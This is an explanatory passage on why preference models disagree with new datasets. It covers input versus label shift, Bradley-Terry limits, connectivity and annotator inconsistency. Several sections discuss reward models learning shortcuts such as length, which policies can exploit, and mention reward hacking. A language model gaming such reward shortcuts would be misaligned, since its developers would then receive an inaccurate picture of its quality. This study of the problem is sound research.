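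Cai and colleagues checked the method on census data, where they could create shifts themselves. They trained a model to predict whether people have jobs, using only people aged 25 or under, and tested it on the general population. The decomposition put 17.2 percentage points of lost accuracy in the new-input term and almost none in the conditional term. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a second version, the training data overrepresented young people but included older people. The harder-mix term grew from 0.2 to 2.0 points, which suggested that the existing data might be enough. Reweighting that data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

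### When the datasets barely overlap

Nothing in $P$ shows how its annotators would judge role-play. Their preference rate and their disagreement with $Q$'s annotators could each be anything from 0 to 100%. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove more generally that if $Q$ covers inputs that $P$ lacks, the average difference in labels over $Q$ has no definite value, and no sample can estimate it. The shared distribution avoids this problem by leaving those inputs out, so its conditional term doesn't cover them. If the datasets have no inputs in common, the decomposition is invalid.

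*Overlap*, the set of comparisons reasonably likely to occur in both datasets, is probably small for many pairs of preference datasets, partly because they use different language models to write the responses. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and trained a classifier to recognise which model had written each response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy stayed above 90% even when the prompts demanded short answers or plain text. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the responses, so the differences go beyond word choice.

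Preference datasets usually differ in their prompts as well. According to *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, prompts in HelpSteer3, a dataset of graded preferences from several annotators, average 565 tokens (words or parts of words), and preferred responses average 389. In the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the averages are 162 and 56. A classifier could identify which dataset many of these comparisons came from by length alone.

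When the classifier's probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1, a few odd comparisons can dominate the result. Suppose that it gives $Q$ a probability of 1% for 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons from $P$, and 90% for the other 100. The 9,900 have a total weight of 99, and the 100 have a total weight of 90. One per cent of the data then carries 48% of the weight in the average, and those comparisons may be unusual in other ways too.

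Splitting the gap should work better for datasets built with the same response model. Sun and colleagues also tested whether the classifier could tell which of two sampling settings one model had used to produce a response, and its accuracy never exceeded about 60%.

### Coarser descriptions of the text

Some differences that let a classifier tell two datasets apart have no effect on what annotators prefer. For example, a classifier can use one model's habit of opening with "Certainly!", which annotators may not care about. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) describes the same problem in medical research, where the two groups are treated and untreated patients and the text is their clinical notes. In its simulation, treatment depended on a single hidden variable, and both groups covered that variable's whole range. Replacing the variable with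 many noisy stand-ins, much as the words of a note stand in for a patient's condition, pushed the estimated probabilities of treatment toward 0 and 1, so the groups looked separate. Adding more stand-ins strengthened the effect. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) cites a proof that strict overlap shrinks to nothing as the number of variables grows, so the problem applies to rich data in general.

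The obvious remedy is to describe each comparison more coarsely. The classifier might use the topic, the difference in length, and whether either response refuses, instead of the full text. Cai and colleagues' formulas work equally well with such features. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) similarly uses a learned representation that keeps enough information from the text to account for confounding but discards enough to restore overlap.

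Discarding information is safe only if that information does not affect the labels or the model's errors. "Borderline" in the worked example is a coarse description. Suppose it covers questions about medicines, on which the model's error is 0.20 in both datasets, and questions about weapons, on which it is 0.70 in both. If medicines make up 80% of borderline requests in $P$ and 20% in $Q$, the error on borderline requests is 0.30 in $P$ and 0.60 in $Q$, as in the table, even though the error on each kind of question is the same in both datasets.

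Rerunning the decomposition with medicines and weapons as separate categories reduces the conditional term from 0.113 to 0.015, or from 54% of the gap to 7%. The remaining 0.015 comes from the small change on ordinary requests. Almost all of the apparent conditional shift has moved into the input terms.

Each further split of the categories leaves less overlap, and it's hard to know when to stop. Zhang and Cai offer a partial check for their setting. If a shortened text contains everything relevant, the errors in predicting treatment should be independent of the errors in predicting the outcome. Dependence shows that something is missing, but independence does not prove that the shortened text is sufficient. The check also assumes that random variation in the outcome has a simple form, which suits continuous outcomes better than a choice between two responses.

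Chen and Xia instead compare labels on similar inputs. They use optimal transport, which matches one dataset's inputs to the other's so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. This mostly pairs each input with one close to it, and they then measure how much the labels differ within pairs. This method gives a definite answer even when the inputs don't overlap. But a small difference between paired inputs, such as one wrong dose in a response, can reverse a preference, so the labels may differ because of the text rather than the annotators. Comparing labels on identical text requires one group to label the other's comparisons.

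### Shifts that cancel, and shifts that depend on the model

The conditional term can be near zero even when the two sets of labels disagree. Suppose the error on ordinary requests had fallen from 0.20 in $P$ to 0.05 in $Q$, while the error on borderline requests still rose from 0.30 to 0.60. The conditional term would be $\tfrac23 \times (-0.15) + \tfrac13 \times 0.30 = 0$, even though the labels had changed for both kinds of request.

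The term also depends on which preference model one tests, because the same change in labels can raise one model's error and lower another's. Suppose 90% of $P$'s annotators prefer response $A$ to response $B$, and 60% of $Q$'s do. A model that picks $A$ has an error of 0.10 on $P$ and 0.40 on $Q$, so the change in labels raises its error by 30 points. If a model wrongly picks $B$, its error falls by 30 points, from 0.90 to 0.60.

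Cai and colleagues found an example of this when they compared two models that classify land use in satellite images. Both were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward. One had ordinary training, and the other used DANN, a technique that pushes a model toward features that look alike in both periods. Each lost about 7 points of accuracy, but the conditional term was −0.04 points for the ordinary model and 5.29 for the DANN model. The images and labels were the same, but each decomposition described the images using the model's own internal features. DANN probably removed differences between the periods that mattered for the labels, so an input shift reappeared as a conditional one, as in the case of medicines and weapons.

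Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, avoids the dependence on a preference model by not using one. The method trains two classifiers to guess which dataset an example came from. One sees only the input, and the other sees the input and the label. If annotators in both datasets would label every input alike, the label gives no further clue about the source. The measure of conditional shift is the improvement that the label brings:

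$$D = \text{CE}(\text{dataset} \mid \text{input}) - \text{CE}(\text{dataset} \mid \text{input, label})$$

CE is cross-entropy, the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the right answer. With equal sample sizes, $D$ ranges from 0 to $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. Opposite shifts cannot cancel each other out, because any change in the labels helps identify the source. In Oda's simulations of pure input shift, $D$ stayed within 0.002 of zero, while a score based on swapping models between datasets, as in a cross-evaluation table, rose to 0.346.

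Oda also simulated a change in annotation guidelines by swapping two easily confused labels for 22% of a dataset on forest cover. The inputs did not change, so no check on them could have detected the swap, but $D$ detected it easily. When Oda instead compared real annotators of an image dataset, split by speed or by accuracy, any difference between the groups was too small to detect, although the method did detect a deliberate corruption of 10% of the labels.

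Preference labels are noisy, so even a large disagreement gives a small $D$. If 90% of one group and 60% of the other prefer $A$ on every comparison, and the inputs overlap perfectly, $D$ is only 0.063. Poor overlap lowers $D$ further, because $D$ cannot exceed the cross-entropy of the classifier that sees only inputs. If that classifier separates the inputs well enough to reach a cross-entropy of 0.05, $D$ is at most 0.05 however much the annotators disagree. Oda therefore treats a small $D$ as inconclusive when the inputs are easy to separate. A large $D$ is more informative, but a poor input-only classifier can inflate it, and Oda built an example in which this caused a false alarm. Oda also tested the method only up to 512 input dimensions, about a third of the size of the text embeddings that Movva and colleagues used.

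### Finding where the shift sits

Averages can also hide a shift that affects few comparisons. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a framework that searches for the affected subgroup. The user first sets a minimum subgroup size and a minimum loss of performance, say 5% of the data and 5 points of accuracy. SHIFT then tests separately whether input shift or conditional shift has caused more than the minimum loss in any subgroup above the minimum size.

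There are too many possible subgroups to test each one, so the method splits the data in two. For conditional shift, it uses one part to estimate the model's expected error on every input under each dataset's labels, and marks the inputs where the difference exceeds the tolerance. It then uses the other part to test whether the loss in the marked subgroup is real. The search and the test use separate data because a search through enough subgroups will always turn up one that looks bad by chance.

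With those settings and enough data, SHIFT should flag the borderline requests in the worked example, where the error rises by 0.30, but not the ordinary ones, where it rises by 0.02. The analysis would still need to exclude role-play, because estimating the error under $P$'s labels there would be pure extrapolation.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, labels changed for only 7.8% of the data and overall accuracy fell by 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests, so it will miss many small shifts. Singh and colleagues recommend subgroups of at least 100 examples.

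If SHIFT finds an affected subgroup, a second stage tests which variables could explain the loss. In one case study, a model was trained on Nebraska census data to predict who has public health insurance, and its accuracy fell by 13.7 points in Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, in which conditional shift had lowered accuracy by 19.4 points, and it flagged demographic variables as a possible explanation. Updating the model only for that subgroup, using only those variables, worked slightly better than retraining it for everyone. The second stage keeps every variable that the test fails to rule out, so with little data it may keep too many.

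The team also tried the first stage on text, comparing the accuracy of a classifier for toxic online comments on those that mention women and on all the others. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on comments that mention women, but SHIFT found a subgroup where it had fallen by more than 5 points through input shift, and no sign of conditional shift. The comments in this subgroup were more often about politics, society, race and identity. For text, the second stage needs variables that people can interpret. The twelve feature descriptions that Movva and colleagues applied to five preference datasets might work, though nobody seems to have tried this yet.

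### Causes of a large conditional term

A large conditional term rules out a pure input explanation only if the recorded inputs include everything relevant that differs between the datasets. In another experiment on census data, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on people in West Virginia, leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The decomposition attributed 6.3 points of the loss to conditional shift and about 2 points to the two input terms together. But much of the apparent change in how characteristics relate to employment came from the missing variable. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

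Preference datasets can also have gaps of this kind. Annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment supplied their own prompts. Someone who types "I'm struggling with a loss" knows whether they lost a person or a job and may judge the replies accordingly, but the dataset may contain only the sentence. If one dataset's users mostly meant a death and the other's mostly meant a job, their preferences would differ on what appears to be the same comparison.

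Sometimes the variable is present but means different things in the two datasets. Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay, and its accuracy fell by 6.1 points. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both input and conditional shift. The team then found that these visits were counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the count, the test for input shift no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup.

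Even with complete and consistent inputs, a conditional term does not establish a difference in values. Feng and colleagues list several reasons a variable can be important to this term: a real difference in how the variable relates to the outcome, differences in measurement error, different definitions of the outcome, and omitted variables. Different values, different instructions or a different mix of annotators could each explain the jump from 0.30 to 0.60 on borderline requests, perhaps in combination with noisy labels. The decomposition would give the same 0.113 in every case.

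## When the preference model is wrong about unfamiliar comparisons

A preference model trained on one dataset can contradict the labels in a second, even if the same people labelled both. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. People prefer $a$ to $b$ 90% of the time and $b$ to $c$ 90% of the time, but they split evenly between $a$ and $c$. The first dataset compares $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $c$, but never $a$ with $c$.

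In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference rate of 90% corresponds to a score lead of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Leads add up, so $a$ leads $c$ by $\ln 9 + \ln 9 = \ln 81$, and the model predicts

$$P(a \text{ beats } c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ln 81}} = \frac{81}{82} \approx 98.8\%$$

If the same people choose between $a$ and $c$ in a second dataset, they split 50-50. The prediction is off by almost 49 percentage points, and more labels on the original two pairs would not correct it.

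People might answer like this if they notice different things in different pairs. Say $a$ is slightly longer and more thorough than $b$, and $b$ is slightly longer and more thorough than $c$. Most readers ignore a small difference in length and choose the more thorough response. The difference in length between $a$ and $c$ is too big to ignore, and half of readers choose $c$ because it is shorter. If every annotator had a fixed ranking instead, at least 80% would prefer $a$ to $c$, because anyone who puts $c$ above $a$ must also put $b$ above $a$ or $c$ above $b$. The model's 98.8% could therefore still be almost 19 points too high.

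### What Bradley-Terry training recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what training does when no set of scores can match the true preference rates. Write $p$ for the preference rate on a comparison and $\hat p$ for the model's prediction. With unlimited data, training finds the scores that minimise the average of

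$$p \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}$$

over the comparisons in the dataset. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when $\hat p = p$ and grows as the two move apart. The result is the closest Bradley-Terry fit to the true rates, weighted by how often each pair appears. A pair that never appears has no weight at all.

In the three-response example, the predictions depend heavily on the weights. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit predicts that $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time, and $a$ beats $c$ 76% of the time, and all three predictions are wrong. If the dataset compares $a$ with $c$ ten times as often as either other pair, the predictions become 52%, 52% and 54%. Two developers could therefore collect labels from the same people, choose different pairs, and get one model that gives $a$ a 98.8% chance of beating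 $c$ and another that gives it 54%.

Bradley-Terry scores can match the true rates exactly if the winning and losing responses to a given prompt are statistically independent. Independence holds by design when one generator writes the good responses and another separately writes the bad ones. It fails when someone makes each good response by editing a bad one, so Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fit such data poorly.

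In simulations with 128 training comparisons, predicted preference rates were off by an average of 6.9 points when Bradley-Terry scores could match the true rates, and by 10.2 points when they couldn't. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors fell to 2.8 and 6.6 points. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so most of the difference between the two cases came from the form of the model, not a shortage of labels.

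### Margin and connectivity

Even when the form of the model is right, its accuracy depends on which comparisons it trained on. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors, margin and connectivity. The *margin* is the true difference in score between two responses. If the model's estimate of the margin is off by 1, it still picks the right response when the true margin is 2, but it can pick the wrong one when the true margin is 0.5.

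*Connectivity* measures how well the training comparisons pin down the score differences that matter in the test. Let $f$ and $g$ be any two scoring functions that the model could learn, and let $\Delta f$ be the difference between the scores that $f$ gives to the two responses in a comparison. Then

$$\lambda = \min_{f,g} \frac{E_{\text{train}}\left[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\right]}{E_{\text{test}}\left[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\right]}$$

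A connectivity of 0.01 means that two scoring functions exist whose average squared disagreement is 100 times as large on the test comparisons as on the training comparisons. The training data hardly distinguish between the two functions, yet their test predictions are quite different. Developers can calculate connectivity before collecting any labels, because the formula doesn't use them. In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was not always good when connectivity was high.

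The team then calculated margin and connectivity for the four models they tested on relabelled UltraFeedback comparisons. Each model had trained on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
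| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests, which is consistent with their low connectivity and accuracy. The Reddit comparisons in Stanford Human Preferences gave better results despite smaller margins. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The formula also gives a connectivity of 1 for a dataset tested on its own distribution, yet UltraFeedback's estimate is about 0.0009, lower than Reddit's. Finding a worst case over thousands of dimensions from a limited sample is hard, so these values are probably a rough ranking at best.

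One reward model labelled every test comparison, so the differences between the four models' scores can't come from differences between groups of test annotators. They could still come from the training labels, because Reddit readers, crowdworkers and GPT-4 supplied those and may have rewarded different things. To rule this out, the team would have had to relabel the training sets with the same reward model.

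### Learned shortcuts

Connectivity falls to zero when two qualities always occur together in the training data. If the longer response is always the more accurate one, a function that rewards length and a function that rewards accuracy rank every pair of training responses the same way. It is then impossible to tell which quality the annotators had in mind, however much of this data there is. *Shortcut learning* happens when a model learns a cue that predicts the training labels but isn't what the annotators cared about. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting, verbosity, expressions of confidence and stock phrases as common shortcuts in reward models.

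A preference model that relies on a shortcut can score far below chance even when annotators don't disagree. Suppose the annotators of two datasets care only about factual accuracy. In the first dataset, the more accurate response is also the longer one in 90% of comparisons, so a model that always picks the longer response scores 90%. In the second, a verbose language model wrote many of the wrong answers, and the more accurate response is the longer one in only 30% of comparisons, so the same model scores 30%. A developer who saw only the 30% score might conclude that the second group dislikes detail.

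A preference model can also use topics as shortcuts. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) gives a toy example in which a model must pick the odd one out. In training, the right answer is always a vegetable among fruit, so the model may learn to pick whatever isn't a fruit. That rule picks the wrong item every time when the odd one out is a fruit among vegetables. Similarly, a model trained on Community Alignment could learn to penalise all environmental advice because the advice there was mostly unrequested. It would then contradict the same annotators when a user asks for such advice.

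Real preference labels contain many surface cues that a model could rely on. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2. In one of the benchmark's six subsets, nine of the ten strongest features had nothing to do with particular words, and length and formatting dominated. In a subset meant to be neutral between the labels, length still had an odds ratio of 2.0. In another subset, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. A model that relies on length would therefore do well on some parts of the benchmark and badly on others. The search covered only the labels, so it shows which shortcuts are available but not whether any particular model uses them.

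Part of the reason that models fall for shortcuts lies in the training procedure. For a model that computes a score as a weighted sum of features, each comparison changes the weights by an amount proportional to

$$(1-\hat p)\,(h_w - h_l)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probability the model gave the winning response, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the winner's and loser's lists of features. Suppose the model gives the winner a 30% chance in two comparisons. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are 2 apart in the first and 0.1 apart in the second, the first changes the weights 20 times as much, although the model was equally wrong about both. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) reports that this distance dominates the training signal in practice. A pair that differs in one wrong dose may barely affect the model, while a pair that differs in layout and length affects it a lot.

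If shortcuts cause some of the contradictions between datasets, a different training procedure should reduce them without new labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* provides some evidence of this. It tests a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, on the suspicion that training pulls a model's internal features toward quirks of the training dataset. For a model trained on a weaker model's labels for UltraFeedback, the penalty raised its advantage over that weaker model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But on the same comparisons, one model trained on HelpSteer3 stayed 2.61 points below the weaker model that supplied its labels, even with the penalty. An improvement from the penalty suggests that the model had been making mistakes but doesn't prove it, because the original language model might already have been closer to the second group's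 preferences.

### When the prompt states the preference

A preference model that generally favours long, structured answers can rank responses wrongly when a user wants something else. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses. Each set answers a single request, with responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes it the best of the four. In one set, which defines armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suits a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

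Zhou and Li tested 24 models on *best-of-N accuracy*, the share of prompts for which a model ranks the intended response above all three others. Random guessing would get 25%. Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose language model prompted to rank the responses, did best at 49.27%. The best model trained specifically to score responses got 49.16%, and it was right 69.97% of the time when choosing between only two responses.

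Each RMGAP prompt describes what the user wants, so two annotators with opposite tastes should still pick the same response if they follow the prompt. A low score therefore points to a generalisation error, in which models fail to adjust to a stated preference, rather than to disagreement between groups of people. The models' rankings also changed with the wording. When Zhou and Li wrote each prompt in three equivalent ways, the trained scoring model kept the same ranking of all four responses in only 57.95% of cases, and Qwen3-235B did so in 16.34%.

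However, we do not know how high a score a good model should get on this test. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and the intended response counts as correct by construction. Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% of the sets by hand, but they do not report how often people choose the intended response. If people chose it only 80% of the time, for example, the models' scores would look less bad.

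### Retrained copies that disagree

A developer usually can't look up the true preference rates, so they have to judge from indirect signs whether a contradiction is the model's mistake. One sign is that several models fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions on a new comparison, which means the training data did not determine the answer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers that were trained on the same data but gave substantially different scores to the same responses.

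Raw scores can exaggerate the disagreement between copies of a preference model, since only the differences between scores affect a copy's predictions. Developers can compare predicted probabilities instead, or add a penalty that keeps each copy's scores centred on zero, as *RewardUQ* (2026) recommends.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) tested how well disagreement among preference models predicts their errors in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*. They had a language model label UltraFeedback comparisons, trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts, and tested them on 37,614 comparisons from prompts that none of them had seen. The same language model supplied the training and test labels, so a change of annotators could not have caused the errors. The models' average prediction was right 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, and 59.4%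 of the time on the tenth where they disagreed most.

That gap is useful, but disagreement only moderately predicted individual errors. A randomly chosen error had more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative measure. The overall error rate was 24.3%, so the most disputed tenth of comparisons contained only about 17% of the errors. Copies also tend to disagree about close calls, where people might choose either way. All the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well disagreement predicts errors on a different dataset, which is where developers need it.

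Other ways of estimating uncertainty have not solved these problems. *RewardUQ* compared four methods, including groups of small scoring layers, groups of models retrained more extensively, and a method that randomly switches off parts of one model. None was consistently best, and the results depended on the size of the model, the training data and the starting model. Larger models were more overconfident.

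A more serious problem is that copies can learn the same shortcut. If all five models have learned to reward length, they make the same mistake and don't disagree, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. Training them on different parts of one dataset doesn't help if length predicts the labels in every part. Even models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

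It helps to vary the type of model as well as the random seed. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained two types on the same labels. One scored each response separately, and the other read both responses and named the better one. The first was more accurate on familiar test data, and the second was more accurate on unfamiliar data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares models with a separate scoring layer to models that derive scores from the probabilities they assign to the text. After training on the same data, the second type performed worse when the wording changed but as well or better when the subject changed. If one type contradicts the new labels and the other matches them, that contradiction is weak evidence that people disagree. But if every type confidently contradicts the new labels, this comparison can't show whether the models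 learned the same shortcut or the second group has different preferences.

### Errors that grow with distance

A second sign is that errors become more common as comparisons get less like the training data. This is plausible, and the connectivity results are broadly consistent with it, but comparisons can differ from the training data in many ways. For example, changes of wording and changes of subject affected the two types of model in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* differently.

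By contrast, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that reward models became more uncertain about responses as the responses moved closer to the centre of the reward models' training data. The study used a group of reward models trained on UltraFeedback to score responses from several language models, each trained with a different penalty for straying from a starting point. Each increase in the penalty tested brought the responses closer to the centre and raised the reward models' uncertainty. The experiment did not measure mistakes about human preferences. Distance from the centre is also a crude measure, since a response can be close to the average of the training data without resembling any single example in it.

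Errors that grow with distance from the training data can also reflect disagreement, because unfamiliar subjects may be the ones that people disagree about most. If a model trained on coding questions does badly on questions about abortion, its errors will grow with distance whether it mispredicts its original annotators' preferences or those annotators disagree with the new ones.

### More labels from the original annotators

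The strongest evidence comes from having the original annotators, or others from the same population, label some of the new comparisons. If retraining on their labels brings the model into agreement with the second dataset, the model had predicted their preferences incorrectly. If the two groups truly differ, the model will still disagree with the second dataset after retraining. In the earlier bomb example, 80% of the original population and 30% of the new one favour a refusal, so a model that correctly learns the first group's preference will still be wrong about 70% of the second group's labels.

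There is little published evidence on this sign because researchers rarely go back to the people who labelled a public dataset. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a setup that would suit such a test, with a large, fixed reward model replacing human annotators through repeated rounds of data collection and training, so the standard of judgement cannot change between rounds. Formenti and colleagues propose labelling the comparisons on which their models disagree, but say nobody has yet established whether correcting the errors found this way makes a preference model more reliable.

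The three-response example also shows how the sign can mislead. When the same people label all three pairs equally often, the prediction for $a$ against $c$ falls from 98.8% to 76%, but more labels in the same proportions will never bring it down to 50%. The remaining error comes from giving each response a single score, though it looks like a disagreement that more data can't fix. Before attributing the error to the annotators, a developer can retrain on the same labels with a model that takes both responses as input together, which can learn a separate preference rate for each pair.

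## Checking whether the labels are stable judgements

If more labels from the original annotators don't settle a contradiction, the next step is to check whether each group would give the same labels again. If someone picks response $A$ today and $B$ next week, neither label is strong evidence of what they value.

The preference rate hides this problem. A rate of 73%, as in the earlier example, can come from annotators who all waver alike or from a settled split between them. Two different annotators agree $0.73^2 + 0.27^2 = 61\%$ of the time in both cases. But an annotator who answers twice agrees with themselves 61% of the time if everyone wavers and 100% of the time if everyone is settled. Write $q$ for one annotator's own probability of picking $A$. Then

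$$P(\text{one person repeats a choice}) - P(\text{two people agree}) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where the variance is across annotators. If the difference is zero, the annotators don't differ from each other in any lasting way, however often their labels conflict. The formula assumes that people answer afresh the second time instead of remembering what they said.

### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers met this problem long before preference models existed. Ghafouri and colleagues start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions months apart and found only weak correlations on several issues. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion. Later research suggested that people give these answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change sharply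 when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem, which is that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose one option and then rate the rejected one higher, or react differently to the same odds described as "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

A *constructed preference* of this kind still contains some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks $A$ in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. A non-attitude contains nothing to learn, but a single label isn't enough to distinguish it from a constructed preference.

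### Four kinds of answer and four tests

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts (which arise when someone misreads the task or doesn't read the response), and genuine preferences, some of which are still unsettled. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where it produces artefacts. They propose four consistency tests to tell these kinds apart.

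| Test | What differs between the two answers | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The occasion | Non-attitude |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | Constructed preference |
| Order | Which response comes first | Low effort or anchoring |
| Cross-item | The item, but not the value at stake | No coherent position, or an unsettled one |

For choices between two responses, an annotator's score on the first three tests is the share of repeated items on which their answers match. For ratings out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues count answers within 15 points of each other as a match. None of the tests can detect an annotator who consistently reads the question in an unusual way.

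Screen position seems to affect people's choices less than those of models that stand in for them. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 returning PRISM participants compare four models, placed in random positions on the screen. If position had no effect, each position should win 25% of the time, and the actual shares ranged from 23.2% to 28.6%. When GPT-4o simulated the same participants and held the conversations itself, the first position won 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%.

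### Identical replies with different ratings

PRISM's annotators rated replies from 1 to 100 on a slider that did not show the number. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where an annotator had scored identical replies from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average difference of 35 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

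They then classified each case by hand:

- 25 were non-attitudes, such as scores of 89 and 15 for an accurate answer about geocaching.
- 14 were constructed preferences. One annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive.
- 4 were artefacts, including a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt (the same annotator also gave it a 1).
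- 1 was a genuine but unsettled preference, about a model that agreed with a political statement.

These cases show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how often, because the search kept only inconsistent cases. The paper also reports that 136 of 683 pairs with similar prompts (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. However, only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies, and different replies to the same prompt can deserve different scores.

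The classification also depends heavily on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. This rule made it almost certain that cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, would be classified as non-attitudes, and all 18 were. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

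Annotators may have scored some of the repeats at the same time. Kirk and colleagues explain that after the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two replies from the same model side by side. A short message can easily produce the same reply twice. One of the 44 cases is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which must have come partway through a conversation, and its scores were 100 and 50. If the annotator saw both copies together, the difference in scores does not reflect a change of mind.

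The most relevant cases for value disagreement are the four that Ghafouri and colleagues coded as value-laden, since conflicting scores for "Hi there!" clearly don't reflect a clash of values. They classified three of the four as constructed and one as genuine. Four cases are too few to show how stable people's judgements are on contested subjects.

### Different wordings of one request

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs with similar meanings and found seven, three of which they judged equivalent. For those three, 70.8% of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls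 while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and not everyone would agree with those decisions. The average rating for the first reactor prompt was 15 points higher than for the second, perhaps because "maximize reactor power output" sounds like a legitimate goal. On a pair of questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of annotators gave the two questions ratings more than 30 points apart.

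In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse, but in 7.9% of ratings the annotator scored that prompt as less harmful by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. This is probably better evidence of non-attitudes than the reactor pair, since it is hard to think of a standard by which the graphic version is less harmful.

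### How often people repeat a choice

Preference models learn from choices, and someone whose ratings change may still choose the same response every time. Direct tests of repeated choices are rare and small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about users, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. "Slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" answers.

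Suppose each person has a settled preference, and each recorded answer differs from it at random with probability $f$. Two answers then agree with probability $(1-f)^2 + f^2$, so 68% agreement implies $f$ is 20%. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The calculation also leaves out the option participants had to answer "about the same".

Asking a question differently can change the answer, even within a single session. In *PRISM-X*, participants both rated and ranked the four models, and the two methods gave the same favourite in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Yet when participants saw a general statement about how AI should behave that they had written two years earlier, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may find it easier to agree with their own words than to write them again. Still, the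 results suggest that people can hold stable principles but apply them inconsistently to particular replies.

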